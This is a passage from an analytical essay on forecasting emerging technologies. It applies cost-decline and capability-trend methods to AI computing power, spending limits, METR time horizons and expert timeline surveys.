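| No figure found | 7 |

If a billion dollars a year counts as arrival, 11 of the 40 arrived, or 28%. The seven without a figure should probably stay in the total, because a forecast that nobody can check is not a success. Funk points out that names such as "mechatronics" and "enviromatics" describe fields of research more than products.

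The count may also have come too early for some of the others. The magazine picked RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Regulators approved the first drug based on it in 2018, and such drugs now sell for billions of dollars a year. Ten years would have been too short a wait to see this, and also too short to see OLED phones if counted from 1987, when Kodak's researchers published their first efficient device.

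Funk then compares the picks with eight technologies the magazine missed that had sales above $10 billion by 2015, including smartphones, cloud computing and tablets. This comparison is much weaker because Funk compiled the second list from experience, after the winners were obvious, so it contains no failures. The comparison shows that the editors overlooked some big markets, but it can't show that anyone else would have spotted them.

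A third check has a different flaw, which is that it covers only start-ups. Funk went through 143 private start-ups valued at a billion dollars or more and found none built on quantum dots, superconductors, quantum computers or new kinds of display, even though OLED displays were already in hundreds of millions of phones. The companies making those displays were subsidiaries of Samsung and LG, so they weren't on the list.

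### How much a handful of cases can support

The two samples chosen in advance give similar rough base rates. Two of Funk and Magee's eight technologies became competitive (25%), and 28% of the magazine's picks reached a billion dollars in sales. The first figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 3% to 65%, while the range for the second is about 16% to 43%. For a technology that experts find promising, one in four over ten to fifteen years seems a reasonable starting estimate, and one in two would need justification.

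The eight cases also refute the idea that fast improvement guarantees arrival, since organic transistors are a counterexample. But eight cases are too few to rank five signals with any confidence. Two of the eight technologies succeeded, and there are 28 ways to pick two from eight. A worthless signal that flagged four technologies would include both successes 21% of the time. One that flagged only two would pick exactly the two successes one time in 28, and with five such signals to try, the chance that at least one does so is about 17%. The full list of 13 would help, but most of it would still be chips, screens and thin films, and it includes no power plant to test whether unit size matters.

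Within those limits, the table shows that three signals did not separate the technologies that arrived from those that failed. Six of the eight had a good rate of improvement, as expected in a list of fast improvers, but four of those six failed. Six also came in small, repeatable units, and four of those failed too. The predicted date slipped for resistive memory and driverless cars, which arrived, as well as for organic transistors, which did not.

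Of the signals, moving thresholds matched the outcomes most closely. Only three of the eight technologies scored yes, including both that succeeded. I would still not rely on this signal much, because every score in that column is a judgement. It is easy to name the threshold that stopped a technology once it has failed, but a forecaster in 2015 would have had to name it before then.

Early buyers were a slightly less accurate signal, positive for four technologies of which the same two succeeded, but they gave forecasters the most usable information at the time because anyone can check whether a sale happened. The strength of the evidence depended on why the buyers paid. Pioneer wanted a bright display for a car stereo, and the OLED was good enough for that in 1997. Most customers for quantum computers are paying to find out what the machines might be good for, which keeps the companies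 going but is weaker evidence that ordinary buyers will follow.

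## Applying the signals to computing power

Chips have one of the best cost records of any technology. In the data that Lafond and colleagues fitted, computer memory had a drift of −0.45 and an exponent of −0.68, so its price fell by 36% a year and by 38% with each doubling of cumulative production. Transistor prices fell faster, by 39% a year and 44% per doubling.

Computing power arrived decades ago, but it is uncertain how long the much faster growth that came with AI can last.

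### What a dollar and a watt buy

AI developers need arithmetic, so the price of an operation is a better measure for them than the price of a transistor. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, shows that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The price of an operation has therefore fallen by 33% a year, a drift of −0.40. That is a little slower than the fall in transistor prices and about three times as fast as the fall in solar module prices.

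To get this figure, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter and divided by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars. It measured performance in bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so a chip doesn't score higher just by using less precise arithmetic. A dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations a second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The random-walk method estimates drift from those two values alone, which gives growth of about 40% a year. The 49% comes from fitting a line through all 12 quarters, with a 90% range of 36–66%.

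Twelve quarters is a short record, and the gains were uneven. Until mid-2024 performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year, a rate that would take 12 years to double it. Then buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. Nvidia's previous best-seller, the H100, gained only about 25% in performance per dollar over three years, so nearly all the improvement depends on new models. A longer comparison supports the trend. Nvidia's GB300, first sold in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Over nine years that is also 49% a year.

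The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves look much cheaper than Nvidia's, partly because Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay and Google's at what they cost Google. Stronger competition could therefore lower the price of an operation without any technical progress.

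Electricity use per operation is falling too. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to multiply their power capacity by 2.5 to 3 in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that to give them about four times as much computing. This implies that each watt will do 1.3 to 1.6 times as much computing as a year earlier.

Peak arithmetic is still an imperfect measure of what a chip can do, because memory often limits how fast it can run a model. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

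These figures also give a rough experience rate. The installed capacity of AI chips, used here as a stand-in for cumulative production, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Dividing the drift of −0.40 by the logarithm of 3.3 gives an exponent of −0.33, or an experience rate of 21%. That is close to solar's rate and less than half the transistor's. AI chips have become cheaper quickly because production has grown very fast.

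The estimate is crude, since AI chips also benefit from progress in making chips for phones and laptops. If it is roughly right, slower growth in production would slow the fall in the price of an operation. Suppose a use of AI computing costs ten times too much today. At the present rate of decline, it would become affordable in about six years. If installed capacity grew by only 50% a year, under Wright's law the price would fall 13% a year and the wait would be 17 years.

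### Cheaper operations, larger runs and a bigger bill

People often say that AI is getting cheaper and that it is getting more expensive, and both are true of different quantities.

| Quantity | Yearly change |
|---|---|
| Price of an operation | Falls by a third |
| Operations used in the largest training runs | Grow 5-fold |
| Cost of those runs | Grows 3.5-fold |
| Anthropic's total spending on computing | Grows 4-fold |
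| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, 2026 to 2027 | Grows at least 1.4-fold (projected) |

The first three rows are consistent with each other. If developers use five times as many operations and each one costs a third less, the total cost should rise about 3.4-fold, which is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 3.5.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, grows because chips do more per dollar, developers spend more on chips, and training runs last longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in compute by 1.4 and by the 1.49 from cheaper chips leaves 2.4-fold annual growth in chip spending.

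| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper operations | 1.49 | 25% |
| More money for chips | 2.4 | 54% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| All three | 5 | 100% |

Longer runs also cost more because they tie up the chips, so about three quarters of the growth came from higher spending. Growth in chip sales divides in almost the same way. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending was 16 times as high, and each dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance.

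In an earlier Epoch AI breakdown for models since 2018, chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. It attributes a larger share of the growth, about a third, to longer training runs. But it leaves out chip prices, so it can't show how much of the gain in speed came from cheaper operations and how much from more expensive chips.

### How much computing a leading model needs

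Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, some model would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026, but no such model is publicly known. Either growth has slowed or companies are keeping their numbers private.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses how AI companies might agree on limits to the pace of development in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

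backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that the limit of 10²⁶ also covers training after the first stage. A commenter points out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. backslashN is concerned that proposals for international agreements often rely on monitoring the biggest computing clusters, which powerful models may no longer need.

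A run of 10²⁶ operations is small by the standards of today's hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, the largest known, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Each H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, using 16-bit numbers. At a third of peak speed, the whole site could finish such a run in less than three days.

The run would also cost less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts that spending at nearly $10 billion. At late-2025 prices, chips that last four years and work at a third of peak speed do about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, so 10²⁶ operations would use up about $27 million worth of chips. If the rest of the data centre triples that, the run would cost about $80 million.

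Most of the money goes to experiments, other training and running models for customers. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on serving customers. A forecaster who wants to know how much computing the industry will buy should therefore look at the total bill. The size of the largest training run is a poor guide to that total, and Kaplan's figures suggest it is also a weaker guide than it used to be to how good the model is.

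This also weakens the 5-fold trend as evidence. The trend follows the five largest models at any time, so a company that builds an excellent model with less computing power drops out of the series. If public estimates are too high for Claude, they may also be too high for other models whose makers disclose nothing.

### Small chips in very large buildings

A chip has the traits that go with fast cost decline. It is small, factories make millions of nearly identical copies, and customers everywhere can use the same model. A data centre has few of these traits. It is large, and it needs land, cooling, permits and a grid connection that differ from place to place. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt site, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

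In the electrolyser and fusion examples, parts that were slow to get cheaper came to dominate the cost. That is less of a problem for computing power, because a chip that does more per watt needs less building and power equipment for each operation. Even if a one-gigawatt site never got cheaper, its cost per operation would fall by 25–37% a year at the efficiency gains implied above. Servers, which contain the chips, account for 60% of the total cost of ownership.

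Memory costs are more likely to stop falling. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, rose from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63% two years later.

The customised parts mostly add time. Companies take about two years to build a gigawatt site, so most of the capacity for 2028 is already under construction or has to start soon. This makes forecasts for the next year or two fairly reliable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies made $156.1 billion of capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February. That was an easy test because the forecast looked only a few weeks ahead, but fusion developers have often failed easier ones.

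### Buyers and what they have promised to spend

AI developers have paying customers on a scale that none of the technologies in the earlier test had. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

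Anthropic's revenue also now exceeds its computing costs. The company spent about $1.50 on computing for every dollar it earned in 2025, and a little under 60 cents in the third quarter of 2026. It still had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than it would earn in a year even at its August rate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) links to another story on the site about stagnant revenue at OpenAI and a forecast that the company will burn $45 billion in cash.

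The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At third-quarter rates, that equals 13 years of revenue or 22 years of computing spending. Anthropic will have spent that much on computing in about two and a half years if its bill keeps growing fourfold a year, or in four years if the bill only doubles each year. Commitments this large are reasonable for a company that expects to keep growing very quickly, but dangerous otherwise.

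Financing is also under strain further up the supply chain. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds during the year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). That is more than 40% of their capital spending, which Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts at nearly $700 billion. The Bank of England called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread.

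Circular deals can make demand look stronger than it is. If a chip maker invests in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on that maker's chips, part of the revenue is the chip maker's own money coming back. Early buyers are good evidence of demand when they pay out of their own budgets, as they do for subscriptions and software contracts. For AI, what final customers pay is therefore better evidence than chip sales.

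### How long the growth can continue

Growth at a constant rate reaches any fixed limit after

years = ln(limit ÷ present level) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, and that figure grows fourfold a year. If that growth continues, Anthropic will be spending $1 trillion a year in ln(25) / ln(4) = 2.3 years, at the end of 2028. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year and would reach that level less than a year later. Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud companies will together invest over $1 trillion in 2027, so it is hard to believe that either company will spend that much alone so soon.

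The same formula gives a date for other limits.

| Limit | Level in 2026 | Yearly growth | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' capital spending equals their operating cash flow | About equal | | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Training runs last as long as is worthwhile, about 9 months | About 7.5 months on trend | 1.4-fold | May 2027 |
| Anthropic's computing bill is $1 trillion a year | $40 billion | 4-fold | End of 2028 |
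| OpenAI and Anthropic use all the world's AI chips | A quarter of them (assumed) | 4-fold, against 2.5-fold for all chips | End of 2029 |
| Cloud companies' capital spending is 2% of world output | $700 billion | 1.43-fold | 2030 |
| AI uses a tenth of the world's electricity | 30 gigawatts (assumed) | 1.7-fold | 2031 |

Growth can continue past the cash limit because companies can borrow, but from here on it depends on lenders and investors as well as customers.

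The nine-month limit on training runs exists because a developer with a fixed release date can train for longer by starting earlier, but gets better chips and methods by starting later. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold, or about fourfold together. A run of T years must start T years before release, so its useful output is proportional to T × 4.05^(−T). That is largest when T = 1 / ln(4.05), which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If methods improved sixfold a year, the best length would be under six months. Once runs reach the limit, training compute can grow only through more or better chips, and its annual growth would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI's 90% range for when this happens is August 2025 to September 2029, so the limit may already have taken effect.

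The date of the chip limit depends on the share of AI computing that OpenAI and Anthropic are assumed to start with. A quarter is plausible, because each may have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, and AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the two companies already have a third, they would reach the limit earlier, in the spring of 2029. In practice their growth would slow well before then, since Google, Meta and other companies also want chips.

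For electricity, 30 gigawatts is a guess at the low end of "tens". If installed computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt grows 1.5-fold, power use grows about 1.7-fold a year. A tenth of the electricity generated worldwide in 2025 averages about 360 gigawatts. Building that much supply by 2031 would be extremely difficult, and local grids would run short earlier.

Every limit in the table except world electricity is due to be reached by 2030, so growth at the leading companies' present rate can probably continue for another two or three years.

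### Reasons to expect a slowdown or more growth

Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

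Growth in the largest single data centres may be slowing too. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Colossus 2 now has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, or about 2.2-fold growth a year. This is weak evidence, because another site could beat Hyperion and developers can train one model across several sites.

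Anthropic's revenue growth also fell, from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, slightly faster than the computing bill. After another similar drop, it would grow more slowly than the bill.

The strongest reason to expect more growth is that customers want more computing power than suppliers can provide. Emberson and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. They acknowledge that direct comparisons are difficult, and cheap or free access inflates demand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also reports that demand exceeds supply, at prices of tens of thousands of dollars a chip.

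Supply can respond quickly when a second maker expands. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. In August 2026, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Bank of England's warning three months later concerns what happens if investors lose confidence, but doesn't predict that they will.

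Total computing power will probably keep growing quickly through 2027, because companies are building the sites and customers are paying. Growth at individual companies will probably slow from fourfold towards the 2.5-fold growth of chip output by about 2029.

### What a slowdown would mean

Even if growth in chip sales slowed, the world would still gain much more computing power each year. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, total sales to date are about 1.67 times the latest year's sales. If sales then stopped growing, installed capacity would still rise by 60% in the first year and 38% in the second, minus any old chips that owners switched off.

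The price of an operation would keep falling, though perhaps more slowly. The generalised Moore's law predicts a fall of a third a year, while Wright's law at the 21% rate predicts 15% in the first year and 10% in the second. The actual fall would probably be between these predictions, if the wartime evidence on experience and time applies to chips.

AI would not necessarily stop improving either, since Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better methods. But he also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for research, partly because finding those methods takes many experiments. A long slowdown in computing would therefore probably affect the methods too.

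The companies that financed the growth would suffer most. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers, and the cloud companies their bondholders, for capacity they ordered expecting much higher sales. Solar module makers are already in a similar position, with far more factory capacity than sales.

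## Applying the signals to AI capability

AI companies sell plenty of products, unlike fusion developers, but they lack the kind of good, agreed unit of progress that physicists have for fusion. A forecaster therefore has to start by choosing what to plot.

### Four measures

| Measure | Recent figures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on software tasks | 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Work that a computer can't score, and reliability above 50% |
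| Price of a fixed level of performance | Falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test | How much more computing each job now uses |
| Training compute for a fixed level | Falls about sixfold a year | What the best new models can do |
| Freelance projects done to a professional standard | 41.3%, up from 2.5% thirteen months earlier | Jobs that depend on talking to the client |

The price measure looks most like an ordinary cost record. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match a given score. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, on a set of hard science questions fell 40-fold a year. Solar modules would take 30 years to get 40 times cheaper. But these are prices per token, and newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a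 finished job can cost more even as the price per token falls. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 in a working year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. It estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given point on that scale falls about sixfold a year. Since the price of an operation also falls by a third each year, training a model to a fixed level gets roughly nine times cheaper annually. At that rate, matching the capability of a $100 million model would cost about $1 million two years later. This trend is useful for predicting when an existing ability will become cheap, but not when models will gain a new one.

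Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A percentage can't be extrapolated like a cost, because at the same rate of growth it would pass 100% in about four months. The curve has to flatten, and two data points aren't enough to tell where.

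Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where one degree is always the same amount of heating. Time horizons are still the easiest of the four measures to compare with a threshold, because an employer knows roughly how long a job takes a person.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. An AI agent then tries each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

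p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β (beta) sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks and was doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

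A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in about nine months, around September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, which models would reach in 22 months, in September 2028.

The random-walk method needs a volatility as well as a drift. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the horizons of the leading models of 2025, and the longest at the end of each quarter were 60, 121, 214 and 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in early 2026. The four changes between these five values have a volatility of 0.18 a quarter. The table uses METR's drift, Student's t distribution and the allowance for runs of good and bad periods.

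| Date | Chance of a horizon of at least 167 hours | Chance of at least 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | 8% | Under 1% |
| November 2027 | 75% | 2% |
| November 2028 | 96% | 60% |
| November 2029 | 98% | 90% |

The odds rise so quickly because the trend is steep and fairly smooth. A typical yearly shock is about 15% of the yearly drift, compared with 150% for solar modules.

Errors in the level of the horizon matter less than one might expect. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At the present pace, horizons grow by that factor in only about four months.

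Errors in the pace matter much more. In the January data, the doubling time was 196 days counted from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to the 27 hours of November implies a doubling time of about eight months. METR measured those two on different tasks, so the comparison is poor, but if the pace were that slow, the working month would be 21 months away and the working year more than four years away.

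The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This probably exaggerates the growth in 2024, when models crossed that range. The quarterly records used here start at one hour, above that range.

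Ho and colleagues offer a cross-check. They expected their capability score, C, to reach about 4.4 by October 2028. Their fitted formula, e^(3.69C − 4.58), converts that score to a time horizon of about 115,000 minutes, or 1,900 hours, which is roughly a working year. They gave the horizon as 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30. If they meant 40-hour working weeks, 17 weeks would be only 680 hours. The agreement is encouraging, but the formula comes from METR's own earlier data, so the two forecasts are not independent.

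Forecasts made this way have a short record, and so far they have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a January 2026 forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this was much too conservative, but the November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast.

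A forecast for models that are not allowed to write out their reasoning did worse. Researchers using data up to April 2026 expected such models to pass a time horizon of seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes already.

### What a 50% success rate hides

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its odds vary from task to task. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of two attempts would succeed 75% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the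 mixed tasks, that figure would be 58%, and no number of attempts would raise it above 67%.

Models reach higher success rates only on much shorter tasks. METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at about 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. The same curve implies 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute, though METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would take many very short tasks to measure. If the 27-hour models have a similar curve, they reach 80% success on tasks of about 5 hours, and month-long tasks are about 18 months away at 80% success, compared with nine months at 50%.

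Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how easily a person can check the result. Suppose the AI succeeds with probability p, checking takes a fraction c of the time the job takes, and the person redoes the job whenever the AI fails. The expected time is then c + (1 − p) of the original, so using the AI saves time if p is greater than c. A 50% success rate is therefore useful for a program that comes with good automatic tests, but worth very little for a market analysis that takes as long to check as to write.

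Long jobs with no checks along the way are harder still. If each of five steps succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed only about a third of the time.

### The thresholds without a clean graph

Time horizons could mislead forecasters as the triple product did in fusion, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can score. *Research acceleration* gives a way to test this. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A model with a 27-hour time horizon and a success curve shaped like GPT-5's should complete about 86% of two-to-four-hour tasks.

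On that evidence, the agents' 50% horizon on real research work is about two and a half hours, a tenth of METR's figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success, where estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times longer than Google's. The 80% comparison is fragile because no model can reach 80% if more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible or too badly described for anyone to do. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument.

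The gap in level is well established, but a gap in pace is less clear. OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the same class of tasks in March. If success falls with task length as it does for GPT-5, the rise from 23% to 46% means that the horizon on real work doubled every 3.8 months, nearly METR's rate. If success falls twice as steeply, the horizon doubled about every seven and a half months. Naam argues that it is growing much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. If the faster rate is right, month-long research tasks are about two years away instead of nine months.

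The average also covers very different kinds of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

AI is further behind on open-ended work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks drawn from its own research, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

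METR's new tests also cover judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers explain the unevenness by pointing out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, works best when a computer can tell which answers are good. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check might not have accelerated in the same way.

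| Threshold | Latest evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long software tasks with checkable answers | 27 hours at 50% success | Doubling every 3.6 months |
| Freelance projects | 41.3% as good as a professional's | Up from 2.5% in 13 months |
| Research tasks of two to four hours at OpenAI | 46% unaided | Up from 23% in seven months |
| Research to an employer's standard | None of six models | A single test |
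| Designing useful evaluations | None judged useful | A single test |
| Effect on company profits | 37% of companies report any | Flat |

The last row is from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. About a quarter of American businesses use AI at all, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

AI is in a better position than fusion was in 1995. For several of its thresholds, including two that measure real work, records over time show improvement. There is hardly any record for judgement, and the record for profits is flat. Repeating the judgement tests with each new generation of models would show whether AI is getting closer to that distant threshold or making no progress.

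### Dates that moved back and dates that moved forward

Some AI milestones have arrived. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016. Companies now sell coding agents, and many buyers find them worth the price. AI replacing a leading laboratory's researchers, or most office workers, is still a prediction.

The dates in early AI predictions receded. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, said that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. It took forty, a forecast slip of 0.75. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the prediction was made, which is a slip of about 1. Experts' predictions were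 similar to those of non-experts.

Go, by contrast, took less time than predicted. In 1997 an astrophysicist told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to win, and it took 19.

Surveys of AI researchers are a better source than scattered predictions because the organisers repeat the same question. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, a slip of −0.2. In 2023 it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. The 2022 survey came just before ChatGPT, so the researchers, like everyone else, were probably reacting to its release. The question's wording had an even larger effect. When the 2023 survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the median was 2116.

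The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about a narrower milestone, AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) said 2047. The earlier surveys used different panels and questions, so these dates can't be used to calculate how far forecasts have slipped.

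The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much earlier dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year but gave somewhat later medians. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a slip of 0.35. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the figure to 75%, a slip of 0.25.

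Meanwhile the group's own dates moved later and then earlier. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of that change came from Kokotajlo lowering the 80% time horizon he required from three years to one, which moves the date about six months earlier if the horizon doubles every four months.

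In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In the group's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it likely in 2027. The date had moved about a year earlier in three months, a slip of about −4. A slip like that cannot last, because the date would soon reach the present. It mostly shows that the earlier evidence had fixed the date only loosely. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon would amount to full coding automation, or whether any finite one would.

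Judging by its record since 2016, AI is no longer a receding technology, but AI forecasters disagree with each other far more than fusion forecasters do. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected a milestone that is, if anything, easier to arrive in 2050, so different definitions alone don't explain the gap.

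### What sets the pace

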